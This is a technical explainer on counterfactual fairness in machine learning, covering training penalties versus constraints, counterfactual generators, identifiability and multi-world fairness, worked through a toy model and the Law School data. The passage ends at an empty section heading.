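# Training penalties for counterfactual fairness and why they do not guarantee it

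## Counterfactual fairness and the idea of a training penalty

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for predictions that statistical and machine-learning models make about people. A model meets it if each person's prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. Lenders, insurers, employers and police forces use such predictions, and they often train their models on records that reflect past discrimination. A model that fits those records well tends to reproduce the discrimination.

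*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard. Existing criteria included demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group and can be checked just by counting the predictions each group received. Kusner and colleagues wanted a criterion for individuals, which they held requires a causal account of how race or sex affects the rest of a person's data. Their definition is still the one in use, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

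Developers often pursue counterfactual fairness by building it into training. Training a model means searching for the settings that minimize a loss, usually the model's average prediction error. A developer can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the model treats people and their counterfactual selves more differently. Whether a model trained this way is counterfactually fair is a separate question, and we need the definition of counterfactual fairness to state it precisely.

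### The definition

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the person's other observed features, Y for the outcome that the model tries to predict, and Ŷ for its prediction. U stands for the background factors: whatever else shapes a person's features, from talent to luck, without being an effect of any observed variable. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

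$$\Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a,U)=y \,\big|\, x,a\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a',U)=y \,\big|\, x,a\big]$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Both sides have the same facts to the right of the bar, which are what the records show about this person. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction that results from setting A to a′ and letting the consequences follow. The left side is the distribution of the person's prediction as things are, and the right side is its distribution had A been a′. U is the same in both, so the two cases are versions of one person. The definition uses probabilities because the records often leave U uncertain. If the records determine U and the model adds no randomness, each side reduces to a single number and the two numbers must be equal. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) puts the idea informally: "we would not make a different prediction for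 this person" had the attribute been different. Scholars dispute what that supposition means when A is race.

Counterfactual fairness must hold for each person. If switching A only had to leave the average prediction unchanged, a model could pass while strongly favouring half of the population and strongly disfavouring the other half, as Kusner and colleagues point out. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) likewise distinguishes this individual-level requirement from interventional fairness, a group-level criterion that compares the distribution of predictions across a population under two imposed values of A, with certain permitted features held fixed. Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it perfectly.

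### Causal models and the three steps

To work out what a person's features would have been under another value of A, we need a structural causal model. Kusner and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining it with three parts: the background factors U, the observed variables (here A and X together), and a set of equations, one for each observed variable, that produce its value from its direct causes and from background factors. The model can be drawn as a causal graph without loops, with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following the arrows.

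Their first example is a car insurer. Aggressive driving (U) makes people more likely to have accidents (Y) and to buy red cars (X). Members of one race (A) also buy red cars more often, but they don't drive more aggressively than anyone else. The graph is A → X ← U → Y. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore charges members of that race more, even though they are no more likely to have accidents.

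Given such a model, computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. *Abduction.* From the person's observed A and X, infer the background factors U, or their probability distribution if the observations leave them uncertain.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for A with the value of interest, a′.
3. *Prediction.* Run the remaining equations with the old U and the new A, and read off the new features.

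Feeding the new features to the predictor gives the counterfactual prediction. None of these steps requires an equation for the outcome, Y. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) deliberately leaves that equation unused, since a learning algorithm can learn the link to Y from the data. The causal model mainly has to explain how A affects X.

The three steps do not change any variable that is not a descendant of A, so a predictor that uses only such variables is counterfactually fair by construction. But Kusner and colleagues concede that in many problems few if any observed features are unaffected by attributes like race and sex.

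### A toy model

An example with one feature shows how these ideas are related. Let A be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let U be a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), independent of A. The observed feature is X = U + A, and the historical score that the model has to predict is Y = X. One can think of U as ability and X as a test result that is one point above ability for members of one group and one point below it for members of the other. Since Y = X, the historical score has the same distortion.

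For a person with A = −1 and x = 0, abduction gives U = 1, because 0 = U − 1. The action step sets A to +1, and the prediction step then gives X = 1 + 1 = 2. This person's test result would have been 2 in the other group. The answer is certain because A and X together determine U.

The *counterfactual gap* is the absolute difference between a person's actual prediction and the prediction for their counterfactual. With the predictor f = X, this person's two predictions are 0 and 2, so the gap is 2. Everyone else has the same gap, since switching A moves X by 2 whatever the value of U. With f = X − A, the two predictions are 0 − (−1) = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the gap is 0. It is 0 for everyone because X − A equals U. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) similarly measures violations by the total effect of A on the prediction.

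Counterfactual fairness reduces measured accuracy in this example. The predictor X reproduces Y without error, while X − A misses by one point for every person, a mean squared error of 1. No counterfactually fair predictor can have a lower mean squared error against this Y, because it has to make the same prediction for both versions of a person, whose scores differ by 2. How much this matters depends on what Y measures. If Y records unfair treatment, part of the error comes from leaving that unfairness out of the prediction.

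Suppose a second person also has x = 0 but belongs to the group with A = +1. Abduction gives U = −1, so the fair predictor returns −1, compared with 1 for the first person. A counterfactually fair model therefore gives different predictions to two people with identical test results. Kusner and colleagues use this same equation to explain that this is not a contradiction, because the two people differ in their background factors and the definition compares each person only with their own counterfactual.

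### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Leaving A out of the inputs to prevent discrimination, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not close the gap in the toy model. The predictor f = X does not use A, but it has a gap of 2 because A affects X. Any predictor that uses only X and increases with X has some gap.

For the red-car graph with linear equations, Kusner and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on X alone is unfair, while regression on X and A together is fair. The toy model shows why if its outcome is temporarily changed to U, to match the red-car example, where accidents depend only on aggression. The best linear predictor from X alone is then X/2, which has a gap of 1. The best from X and A is X − A, which has no gap because it subtracts A's contribution from X. A model can't make this correction if the sensitive attribute is removed from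 its inputs.

However, including A does not always remove the unfairness. For the historical score Y = X, regression on both inputs gives X a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0, since that fits the record perfectly, and the gap is 2 again. Kusner and colleagues give a policing example with the same problem. Segregated housing ties a resident's neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more recorded arrests there. A model that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race reproduces the effect of the policing. When A has influenced the outcome itself, training for accuracy pushes the model towards unfairness, so training needs something besides accuracy to counter it.

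### The Law School data

Much of the experimental work on counterfactual fairness uses one set of real records, usually under the name Law School. They come from a study by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the body behind the LSAT entrance exam. Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, followed students who entered American law schools in the autumn of 1991. Of the 172 schools that the council invited, 163 took part, and 27,478 students agreed to the release of their results. Fairness had a part in the study from the start: the council wanted to test rumours that very few students of colour went on to pass the bar exam. (Their eventual pass rate turned out to be 84.7 percent.)

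Fairness researchers usually use the records to predict a student's first-year law school grade from the LSAT score and the grade average before law school, with race, and sometimes sex, as the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues report 21,790 students, while *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a version with 20,798 students and 12 attributes. In that version, the first-year grade is on a standardised scale from −3.35 to 3.48, so prediction errors are not in ordinary grade points.

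Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex affect the LSAT score and both sets of grades, so no observed feature was safe to use. In one version of their method, they assumed a hidden factor, the student's knowledge, and predicted from an estimate of it. In another, they predicted from the parts of the LSAT score and earlier grades that race and sex could not explain. These parts correspond to X − A in the toy model, but with fitted coefficients. They compared both versions with an ordinary model that used every feature and one that left out race and sex.

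| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge only | 0.929 |
| Unexplained parts of LSAT and grades | 0.918 |

To test the first two models for fairness, they took the hidden-knowledge model as the truth, generated counterfactual students from it, and compared the predictions. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of the model with all features and, to a lesser extent, those of the model without race and sex. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, but only because sex barely affected grades and test scores in the fitted causal model. The fairness result therefore depends on the assumed causal model as well as on the predictors. The accuracy figures don't depend on that assumption, and they were worse for the two fair models, as the toy model suggests.

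### Penalties and constraints

A developer can also keep all the features and discourage violations during training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) sorts fairness methods by where they intervene: pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training objective, and post-processing changes the predictions of a finished model. A penalty is a form of in-processing. Its general form is

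$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,a_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(f)$$

where n is the number of people in the training data, ℓ is the prediction loss for one person, and vᵢ(f) is the size of the violation for person i, for instance the counterfactual gap. The penalty weight λ, zero or larger, sets how much violations count against accuracy. Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, used an objective of this kind in 2017, adding up the violations under several rival causal models. They saw a practical advantage in it: the developer needs counterfactuals only during training, and nobody has to infer the background factors of a new applicant. Chikahara uses the same template for interventional fairness, with a different measure of violation in the second term.

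In the toy model, take squared error as the loss and the counterfactual gap as the violation, and set λ to 0.5.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Counterfactual gap | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X − 0.5A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X − A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle predictor has the lowest score of any function of X and A, so training that works perfectly will produce a model that removes only half of the unfairness.

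With a constraint, by contrast, training minimises the prediction loss only among models for which vᵢ(f) is zero, or at most a stated tolerance ε, for every person. Any other model is ruled out, however accurate it is. With ε = 0, the toy problem has one solution, X − A.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty changes the problem. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check the finished model against, while a penalty sets only how heavily violations count against the model's other objectives. In their example, a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap ends up with a small one in return for accuracy, and the gap goes unnoticed if its developer reports only accuracy. Lowering the penalty weight λ relaxes the requirement, as raising the constraint's tolerance ε would, but it can look like routine tuning.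 Their objection covers only non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool when fairness is one aim among several.

Some developers want that flexibility. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), which deals with insurance, proposes a higher λ where regulators are strict, as they might be about pricing, and a lower one for tasks such as customer retention. This is reasonable if fairness is a matter of degree, but it is of little help to a regulator who wants a gap of zero. At λ = 0.5, the toy model leaves every person with a gap of 1, even when the causal model is correct and the training has worked as intended.

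## Producing the counterfactuals that a penalty compares

A penalty on the counterfactual gap requires counterfactual features for every person in the training data. No dataset contains these features, so the developer has to use a counterfactual generator, a procedure that takes a person's record and estimates what their features would have been with a different value of A.

Common generators of counterfactuals for tabular data are hand-written causal models, variational autoencoders and optimal-transport maps. For text, developers often just swap words such as "he" and "she". The penalty doesn't test whether the counterfactuals are correct, so if the generator is wrong, the model learns to equalise its predictions for the wrong pairs of inputs.

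### Causal models written by hand

A developer can write down the structural equations and fit them to the data, as Kusner and colleagues did for the law school records. In the version with hidden knowledge, K, they took K to be a standard normal variable, independent of race (R) and sex (S), that affects all three scores. The grade average before law school, for instance, has a normal distribution with mean

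$$b + w_K K + w_R R + w_S S.$$

The LSAT score has a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, and its mean is the exponential of a similar sum. Kusner and colleagues estimated the weights and a probability distribution of K for each student from the training records. The action and prediction steps then use this distribution to produce the student's counterfactual scores.

Their other version, which predicts from the unexplained parts of the scores, is simpler to use as a generator. Each score is a baseline plus contributions from race and sex plus an error term, so changing a student's race adds or subtracts a constant. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, applied a linear model of this kind to the Black and white students in the data. To create each Black student's counterfactual, the model added the same number of points to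 the LSAT score and the same amount to the grade average. Equations with the wrong form can easily produce people who could not exist, and some of these counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible.

This approach also requires a lot of knowledge. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. At the weakest level, the developer knows only which features A does not affect, which is enough to choose safe inputs but not to generate counterfactuals. A penalty needs one of the two stronger levels, which assume either hidden causes such as K or a fully deterministic set of equations. De Lara and colleagues consider this unrealistic with many features, because experts would have to agree on the graph, the equations and the distribution of the background factors for every new dataset. Algorithms can infer some causal graphs from data, but the equations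 would still have to be specified.

### Variational autoencoders

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict long hospital stays and deaths for 129,633 patients using 368,117 features, far too many for handwritten equations. They therefore trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a patient's features and A into a probability distribution over a latent variable, a list of numbers that stands in for U. The decoder takes the latent variable and A and rebuilds the features and the outcome.

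To produce a counterfactual, we encode the patient's record with their real A to infer U, then decode U with a different A. This follows the same three steps of abduction, action and prediction, with networks in place of known equations. The method assumes that U and A are independent and together cause everything else in the record.

The networks are trained to rebuild records accurately. Pfohl and colleagues added two training terms based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One pulls the latent variable's overall distribution towards a standard normal. The other does the same within each group, so that the latent variable has the same distribution whatever the value of A. Later papers call this generator mCEVAE because it modifies CEVAE, an earlier causal-effect autoencoder.

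### How leakage hides unfairness

The group-by-group term guards against leakage, where the latent variable still contains information about A. When leakage occurs, switching A in the decoder changes only part of what A affects.

The toy model shows the consequences. Suppose that the encoder returns L = U + cA instead of U, where c runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (full leakage). The decoder can still rebuild X perfectly, as L + (1 − c)A. But if we hold L fixed and switch A, X moves by 2(1 − c) when it should move by 2. The measured gaps of three predictors change accordingly:

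| Leakage | Measured gap of X | Measured gap of X − 0.5A | Measured gap of X − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 (correct) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Full leakage reverses the ranking, so the biased predictor X looks perfectly fair and the fair predictor X − A looks as unfair as X really is. With c = 0.5, a heavy penalty leads to X − 0.5A, which has a real gap of 1 for everyone. Accuracy also favors X − 0.5A over X − A, because it fits the historical score better. The reconstruction error is zero for every c, so it can't be used to detect the leakage.

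Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, attribute CEVAE's poor results on UCI Adult, a standard set of income records, to this mechanism. They calculated that switching gender changes the probability of a high income by 0.194 in the real data, while CEVAE's estimate was 0.095. A penalty that used CEVAE's counterfactuals would have missed about half of the average effect.

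The estimate from mCEVAE was better, at 0.148, but Kim and colleagues argue that its MMD terms create the opposite problem by removing everything that correlates with A from the latent variable, including things that A did not cause. In one of their examples, which uses photographs of celebrities, the attribute to switch is whether the person has a moustache. Most people with moustaches are men, but having a moustache does not cause someone to be male, so the counterfactual for a woman should be the same woman with a moustache. mCEVAE could not produce this image for many of the women.

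Their own generator, DCEVAE, has two latent variables, one for the features that A affects and one for those it does not. The developer first sorts the features into these groups by hand. For the income records, with gender as A, they put race, age and native country in the unaffected group and everything else in the affected group. Training makes the latent variable for the affected features independent of A, while the other may correlate with A. To produce a counterfactual, the generator switches A and changes the affected features but keeps the unaffected ones as they were. The estimated effect of gender was 0.183, close to the figure from the real data. But if the developer wrongly lists a feature as unaffected, the generator holds it fixed, and the penalty does not measure any unfairness that reaches the prediction through it.

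Another way to reduce leakage is to train an adversary, a network that learns to recover A from the latent variable while the encoder learns to prevent it. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) compared this with MMD terms for a categorical sensitive attribute. The adversary left less dependence between the latent variable and A than the MMD terms did, and the least when the encoder did not receive A as an input.

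But low dependence on A doesn't show that the encoder has recovered U. In the toy model, an encoder that is not given A cannot compute X − A. It could return the absolute value of X, which is a poor substitute for U but is independent of A because the two groups' scores are mirror images around zero.

U and A should be independent across the whole population, but not among people with the same features. In the toy model, the two people with x = 0 have U = 1 and U = −1 because they belong to different groups. Kusner and colleagues criticise an earlier autoencoder for pushing the latent variable towards the same distribution in both groups given the same X, which they call neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

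Some work with formal guarantees avoids estimating the latent variable. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the features and A determine it exactly, and that the formula for recovering it is known.

### Optimal-transport maps

An optimal-transport map produces counterfactuals without a latent variable. Many maps can turn one group's distribution of features into another's, and the optimal one changes people's features the least on average, with change usually measured by squared distance. A person's counterfactual is the set of features that the map assigns to them.

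With a single feature, the map preserves rank, so someone at the 84th percentile of their own group moves to the 84th percentile of the other group. In the toy model, everyone with A = −1 moves up by 2, which is correct.

De Lara and colleagues give an example using the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. Their map turns a man of 190 cm and 80 kg into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. They also fitted a map to the law school records, using 800 Black and 800 white students. It paired students much as the linear causal model did, but produced no impossible grades because it moves people only to where the other group's data lie. The pairings were poor for students with unusual scores, who had few others near them.

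They prove that the map gives the true counterfactuals under three main conditions:

- None of the features causes A, and A shares no hidden causes with them.
- A person's features and A determine their background factors.
- The true change from one group to the other has a particular mathematical form (it is the gradient of a convex function).

All three hold for linear models with additive errors in which A has no causes among the features, provided the features are continuous.

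The first condition fails if the groups differ for reasons other than A. Suppose the men in a dataset are older because of how the data was collected. The map will then make a woman older when it turns her into a man, the same mistake Kim and colleagues found in mCEVAE.

For the third condition, De Lara and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂. Changing A from 0 to 1 should leave a person's X₁ the same and raise their X₂ by X₁², but any optimal map for squared distance must change X₁ for some people.

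The method also requires a separate map for each pair of groups, so the six racial and ethnic categories in the hospital study would need 15 maps. De Lara and colleagues later train predictors on pairs from such maps, but they warn that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, some way of pairing the groups makes it look counterfactually fair. They want practitioners to justify their choice of pairing, because a developer could pick one to suit the model.

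### Why the data cannot settle the matter

A larger dataset or a better network would reduce some of these errors, but the data would still not determine the counterfactuals. Comparing the toy model (model 1) with a second model shows why. Model 2 has the same equation for people with A = −1, but X = −U + 1 for people with A = +1. U might be assertiveness in a workplace where assessors reward it in one group and punish it in the other.

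Because U and −U both have a standard normal distribution, both models give X a mean of −1 in the first group and 1 in the second, with variance 1 in each. The historical score Y equals X in both models. We therefore cannot distinguish the two models from data on A, X and Y, however many people the data cover.

Now take the person with A = −1 and x = 0 again, whose U is 1 in both models. Their counterfactual X is 2 in model 1, as before, but −1 + 1 = 0 in model 2. The predictors' gaps for this person are:

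| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value of X | 2 | 0 |
| Gap of X | 2 | 0 |
| Gap of X − A | 0 | 2 |
| Gap of the absolute value of X − A | 0 | 0 |

A developer who trains on model 1 will penalise X and favour X − A. If model 2 is true, X − A equals U for people with A = −1 and −U for their counterfactuals. The gap between the two values is 2 for this person and larger for people with more extreme values of U.

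A quantity is identifiable if the observable data and the stated assumptions together determine it. This person's counterfactual isn't identifiable from the data and the causal graph, because both models have the same graph. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would not help, since it would produce the same two distributions of X. Kusner and colleagues point out that, in general, infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, experimental or not, and conclude that the untestable parts of a causal model are conjectures.

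Stronger assumptions can narrow the possibilities. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work on identifying counterfactuals into approaches that constrain the causal structure and those that constrain the mechanisms (the equations). The toy example needs a constraint on the equations.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, study one such constraint. They consider a single feature affected by A and assume that, within each group, it always rises or always falls with its background factor. Only two counterfactuals then fit the data: the value at the person's own percentile in the other group, and the value at the mirror-image percentile. The generator they propose, a pair of competing neural networks, converges to one of the two. In the toy model, x = 0 is at the 84th percentile of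 the group with A = −1. In the other group, the 84th percentile is 2 and the 16th is 0, so the two possibilities are the answers of models 1 and 2. If we also assume that U pushes X in the same direction in both groups, only the value 2 remains. Ma and colleagues add that when the feature varies little within a group, the two answers are close together and the choice hardly matters.

None of the generators solves this problem from data alone. Whoever writes a model by hand assumes an answer. Optimal transport chooses the map with the smallest average squared distance, which is 4 here. Moving everyone from x to −x, as model 2 does, would also turn one group's distribution into the other's, but the average squared distance would be 8. Actual counterfactuals need not minimize this distance.

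An autoencoder may produce either answer, or a different one, depending on its design and training. Ma and colleagues note that the latent variables of mCEVAE and DCEVAE are not identifiable. Kim and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right effects, but only if it first recovers the joint distribution of the observed and latent variables, and the latent variables are never observed. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a model they judge fair under their generator may actually be unfair.

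One response is to look for a predictor that is fair under every plausible model, as Russell and colleagues do by training against several causal models. The absolute value of X − A equals the absolute value of U in both toy models, so it has no gap in either. However, it discards the sign of U, and without the sign it doesn't help predict the historical score. The best predictor of that score that is fair in both models is a constant 0, which has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 for X − A.

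### Choosing and checking a generator

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows about how A affects the features.

| Generator | What the developer needs to know | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten causal model | The graph, the form of the equations and often the distribution of the hidden factors | Equations that fit badly and produce impossible people |
| mCEVAE | That one hidden variable, independent of A, produces the features together with A | Leakage, or changes to features that only correlate with A |
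| DCEVAE | Which features A affects | Leakage, or features sorted into the wrong group |
| Optimal-transport map | That differences between the groups come from A, and that the cost is sensible | Wrong pairings when A affects the features in complicated ways |

A handwritten model is the best choice when there are few features and experts can defend the equations, because anyone can see and dispute its assumptions. When the graph is known but the equations are not, neural causal models can learn them. Autoencoders suit records with very many features, and DCEVAE is safer than mCEVAE if some features differ between the groups for reasons other than A. Optimal transport is reasonable when nobody can supply a graph, A has only a few values, and A plausibly accounts for the differences between the groups.

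Several checks are worth making before training a predictor on the output:

- Compare one group's counterfactuals with the real members of the other group. If A has no causes among the features and shares no hidden causes with them, the two distributions should match. In the toy model with c = 0.5, the counterfactuals of people with A = −1 would average 0, while the real members of the other group average 1.
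- For an autoencoder, try to predict A from the latent variable. If this works better than chance, find out whether the information comes from leakage or from features that A did not cause.
- Look for impossible values, and for changes in features that A cannot affect, such as a person's year of birth when A is sex.
- Test the generator on simulated data, where the true counterfactuals are known. Ma and colleagues built simulated versions of the law school records for this reason.

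These checks can expose leakage and badly fitting equations, but they can't show whether model 1 or model 2 is correct. Both models reproduce the other group's distribution exactly, and both have a latent variable that is independent of A. Simulated data can't settle the question either, because whoever writes the simulation has to pick one of the models first. The developer needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one model, such as evidence that ability raises test scores in both groups. Without such a reason, they should calculate the predictor's gaps under both models and report both sets, including the larger gaps.

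## Penalties on the difference between paired predictions

Once every person in the training data has a counterfactual record, a developer can run the model on both records and penalise the difference between the two predictions. This is the most direct penalty because that difference is the counterfactual gap. The developer must also choose how fast the penalty grows with the gap, how to combine gaps across people, and which form of the prediction to compare.

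### Absolute, squared and hinge penalties

A penalty can use the absolute gap or its square. A hinge penalty uses max{0, gap − ε}, which counts only the part of the gap above a tolerance ε. To see how they differ, suppose three models make predictions for the same ten people and ε is 0.2.

| Penalty | Everyone has a gap of 0.1 | Everyone has a gap of 0.3 | One person has a gap of 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
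| Average absolute gap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average squared gap | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Average hinge | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Share of people above ε | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest gap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The average absolute gap can be the same whether everyone has a small gap or one person has a very large one. Squaring gives large gaps more weight but barely penalizes small ones. In the toy model with λ = 1, the absolute penalty removes the gap completely, while the squared penalty leaves a gap of 0.4. A hinge penalty with ε = 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.5 because it doesn't penalize gaps within that tolerance.

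Counterfactual fairness has to hold for each person, so penalizing the largest gap matches the definition most closely. But this is awkward in training because a single record determines the penalty at each step, and that record may have the largest gap only because its counterfactual is wrong. The training methods described below all use averages, which can be low even when a few people have large gaps.

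*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) argues that existing penalties are only proxies and do not enforce the exact definition. This is too strong in one case. If the average absolute or squared gap is exactly zero over all people and all their possible counterfactuals, then nobody has a gap and the definition holds, assuming the counterfactuals are right. But trained models rarely reach exactly zero, and a nonzero average does not show who has the gaps or how large each one is.

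Making all predictions more alike also lowers each of these penalties. In the toy model, 0.5X and X − 0.5A both have a gap of 1, but their mean squared errors are 0.5 and 0.25, so training will favour X − 0.5A if the model can use A. A linear model that uses only X can reduce the gap only by shrinking its predictions towards a constant. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the predictions still vary.

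### Probabilities, logits and decisions

If the model outputs probabilities, the developer can compare either the probabilities or their logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the unbounded score that many classifiers compute first and then convert into a probability. A rise from 1% to 2% changes the logit by 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% changes it by only 0.04. A penalty on the squared difference in probabilities treats the two changes equally, but a penalty on the squared difference in logits is about 300 times as large for the first.

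Pfohl and colleagues used the squared difference in logits for their hospital predictions, adapting a penalty that others had designed for text classifiers. Logits are a sensible choice here because doubling a patient's estimated risk of death from 1% to 2% may well matter more to a doctor than raising it from 50% to 51%.

Pfohl and colleagues' penalty is also unusual in applying only when the patient and the counterfactual patient have the same outcome. They reason that overestimating a patient's risk can be as harmful as underestimating it, so if a patient would have died as a member of one group and survived as a member of another, the predictions should differ too. A separate term in their objective trains the model to predict the counterfactual patient's outcome, which the autoencoder also generates.

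This version works only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. In the toy model, switching A changes everyone's historical score, so the penalty would never apply, even to the biased predictor X. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination in care may have corrupted the outcomes in hospital records.

Neither probabilities nor logits track final decisions closely. With a cut-off at 50%, predictions of 49% and 51% lead to different decisions, while 55% and 95% lead to the same one. An auditor may care more about decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes one decision-based measure, the share of people with a negative decision whose counterfactual gets a positive one. Such measures are hard to train on because they change only when a prediction crosses the cut-off, and small adjustments to the model usually don't cause that.

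### Approximate fairness under rival causal models

Russell and colleagues introduced the hinge penalty for use when experts disagree about the causal model. In their example, a university wants to predict which students will graduate on time. One expert thinks that race affects whether a student needs a job, and that a job cuts into study time. Another thinks that race also affects study time directly, or that having a job directly affects graduation. A strict meritocrat might reject any adjustment to the hours a student has studied, whatever caused them.

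Exact fairness under all such models is usually unattainable. Each model that produces different counterfactuals adds constraints, and with enough models only a constant prediction satisfies them all. Even two models can rule out everything but a constant prediction if one has Gaussian noise, because a person's counterfactual could then have almost any features.

Russell and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition. A predictor f satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if, for every person with features x and attribute a, and for every other value a′,

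$$\Pr\Big(\big|f(X_{A\leftarrow a},a)-f(X_{A\leftarrow a'},a')\big|\le \varepsilon \;\Big|\; X=x,\,A=a\Big)\;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

Here X with the subscript A ← a′ stands for the person's features had A been a′. The probability reflects uncertainty about this one person's background factors. If δ is 0.1 and a student's knowledge is uncertain, up to 10% of that student's possible counterfactuals, weighted by probability, may have a gap above ε. The condition still has to hold for each student, so the developer cannot use δ to ignore 10% of them.

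If the causal model determines every counterfactual exactly, only δ = 0 matters. In the toy model, X − 0.5A then meets the condition only when ε is at least 1. Russell and colleagues note that when counterfactuals are uncertain, setting both ε and δ to zero is stricter than the original definition, because it requires the predictions themselves to be equal, not just their distributions. The two requirements are equivalent for a predictor that uses only the recorded features and A. The person's actual prediction is then a single number, and the counterfactual prediction has the same distribution only if it equals that number.

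The tolerance lets a predictor meet the condition under causal models that contradict each other. For toy models 1 and 2, the best exactly fair predictor was a constant 0, with a mean squared error of 2. With ε = 1, we could instead predict X but cap the predictions at −0.5 and 0.5. No two predictions can then differ by more than 1, so the condition holds under both models, and the error falls to about 1.06. But the condition also holds under every other causal model, including absurd ones. Meeting it therefore means little when the predictions span a range no wider than ε.

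### From the definition to a training objective

The obvious penalty for this definition is an indicator, which equals 1 when a person's gap reaches ε and 0 otherwise. Like a count of decisions, it is flat except where it jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Russell and colleagues replaced it with the hinge. When the counterfactual is uncertain, they draw several samples of it and average the hinge over them.

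The replacement changes what the penalty measures. In the table above, everyone with a gap of 0.3 violates the tolerance of 0.2, but their average hinge is 0.1. A gap just above the tolerance adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the average hinge is exactly zero, all gaps are within ε, but a small positive value could come from many slight violations or a few serious ones.

With m causal models, the violation for person i in the training objective becomes

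$$v_i(f)\;=\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{a'\neq a_i}\mu_j(f,x_i,a_i,a'),$$

where μⱼ is the hinge for person i and alternative value a′, calculated with counterfactuals from causal model j. Russell and colleagues call the method multi-world fairness. They considered giving each causal model a probability and averaging the fair predictors of the different models, but rejected the idea for two reasons. The averaged prediction might be badly unfair to someone under one of the models, or even under all of them. And a regulator might demand a limit on the worst violation under any plausible model.

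The sum in the objective does not provide such a limit either, because a low penalty under one model can offset a high penalty under another. The protection has to come from the choice of λ, which is the last step of their algorithm:

1. Fit each causal model to the training data.
2. Sample counterfactuals for every person under every model.
3. For each λ in a list of candidates, train a predictor. At each training step, take a random batch of people with their counterfactuals, compute the gradient of the objective and update the predictor.
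4. Choose the smallest λ whose predictor satisfies the (ε, δ) condition.

The objective does not contain δ, so δ matters only in step 4. A small λ is preferable because an overly large one lowers accuracy and makes training numerically unstable.

Russell and colleagues expect the search to succeed because, they argue, a large enough λ will make the penalty dominate the prediction loss, and any solution will then satisfy the condition with δ = 0. They do not prove this formally. They also leave the statistical behaviour of their estimator to future work, so they do not establish how closely fairness measured on a sample matches fairness in the population.

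They make a stronger claim about models that are linear in their weights, which include support vector machines and many kinds of regression. For these models, they say that the expected hinge is a linear function of the weights, so training can find the best possible solution. The function is convex, not linear. In the toy model, a predictor w₁X + w₂A has a gap of 2|w₁ + w₂|. The weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both give a gap of 2, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a gap of 0, where a linear function would give 2. Their conclusion still holds, because a convex penalty added to a convex loss has no false minima in which training could get stuck, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

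### The Law School and COMPAS experiments

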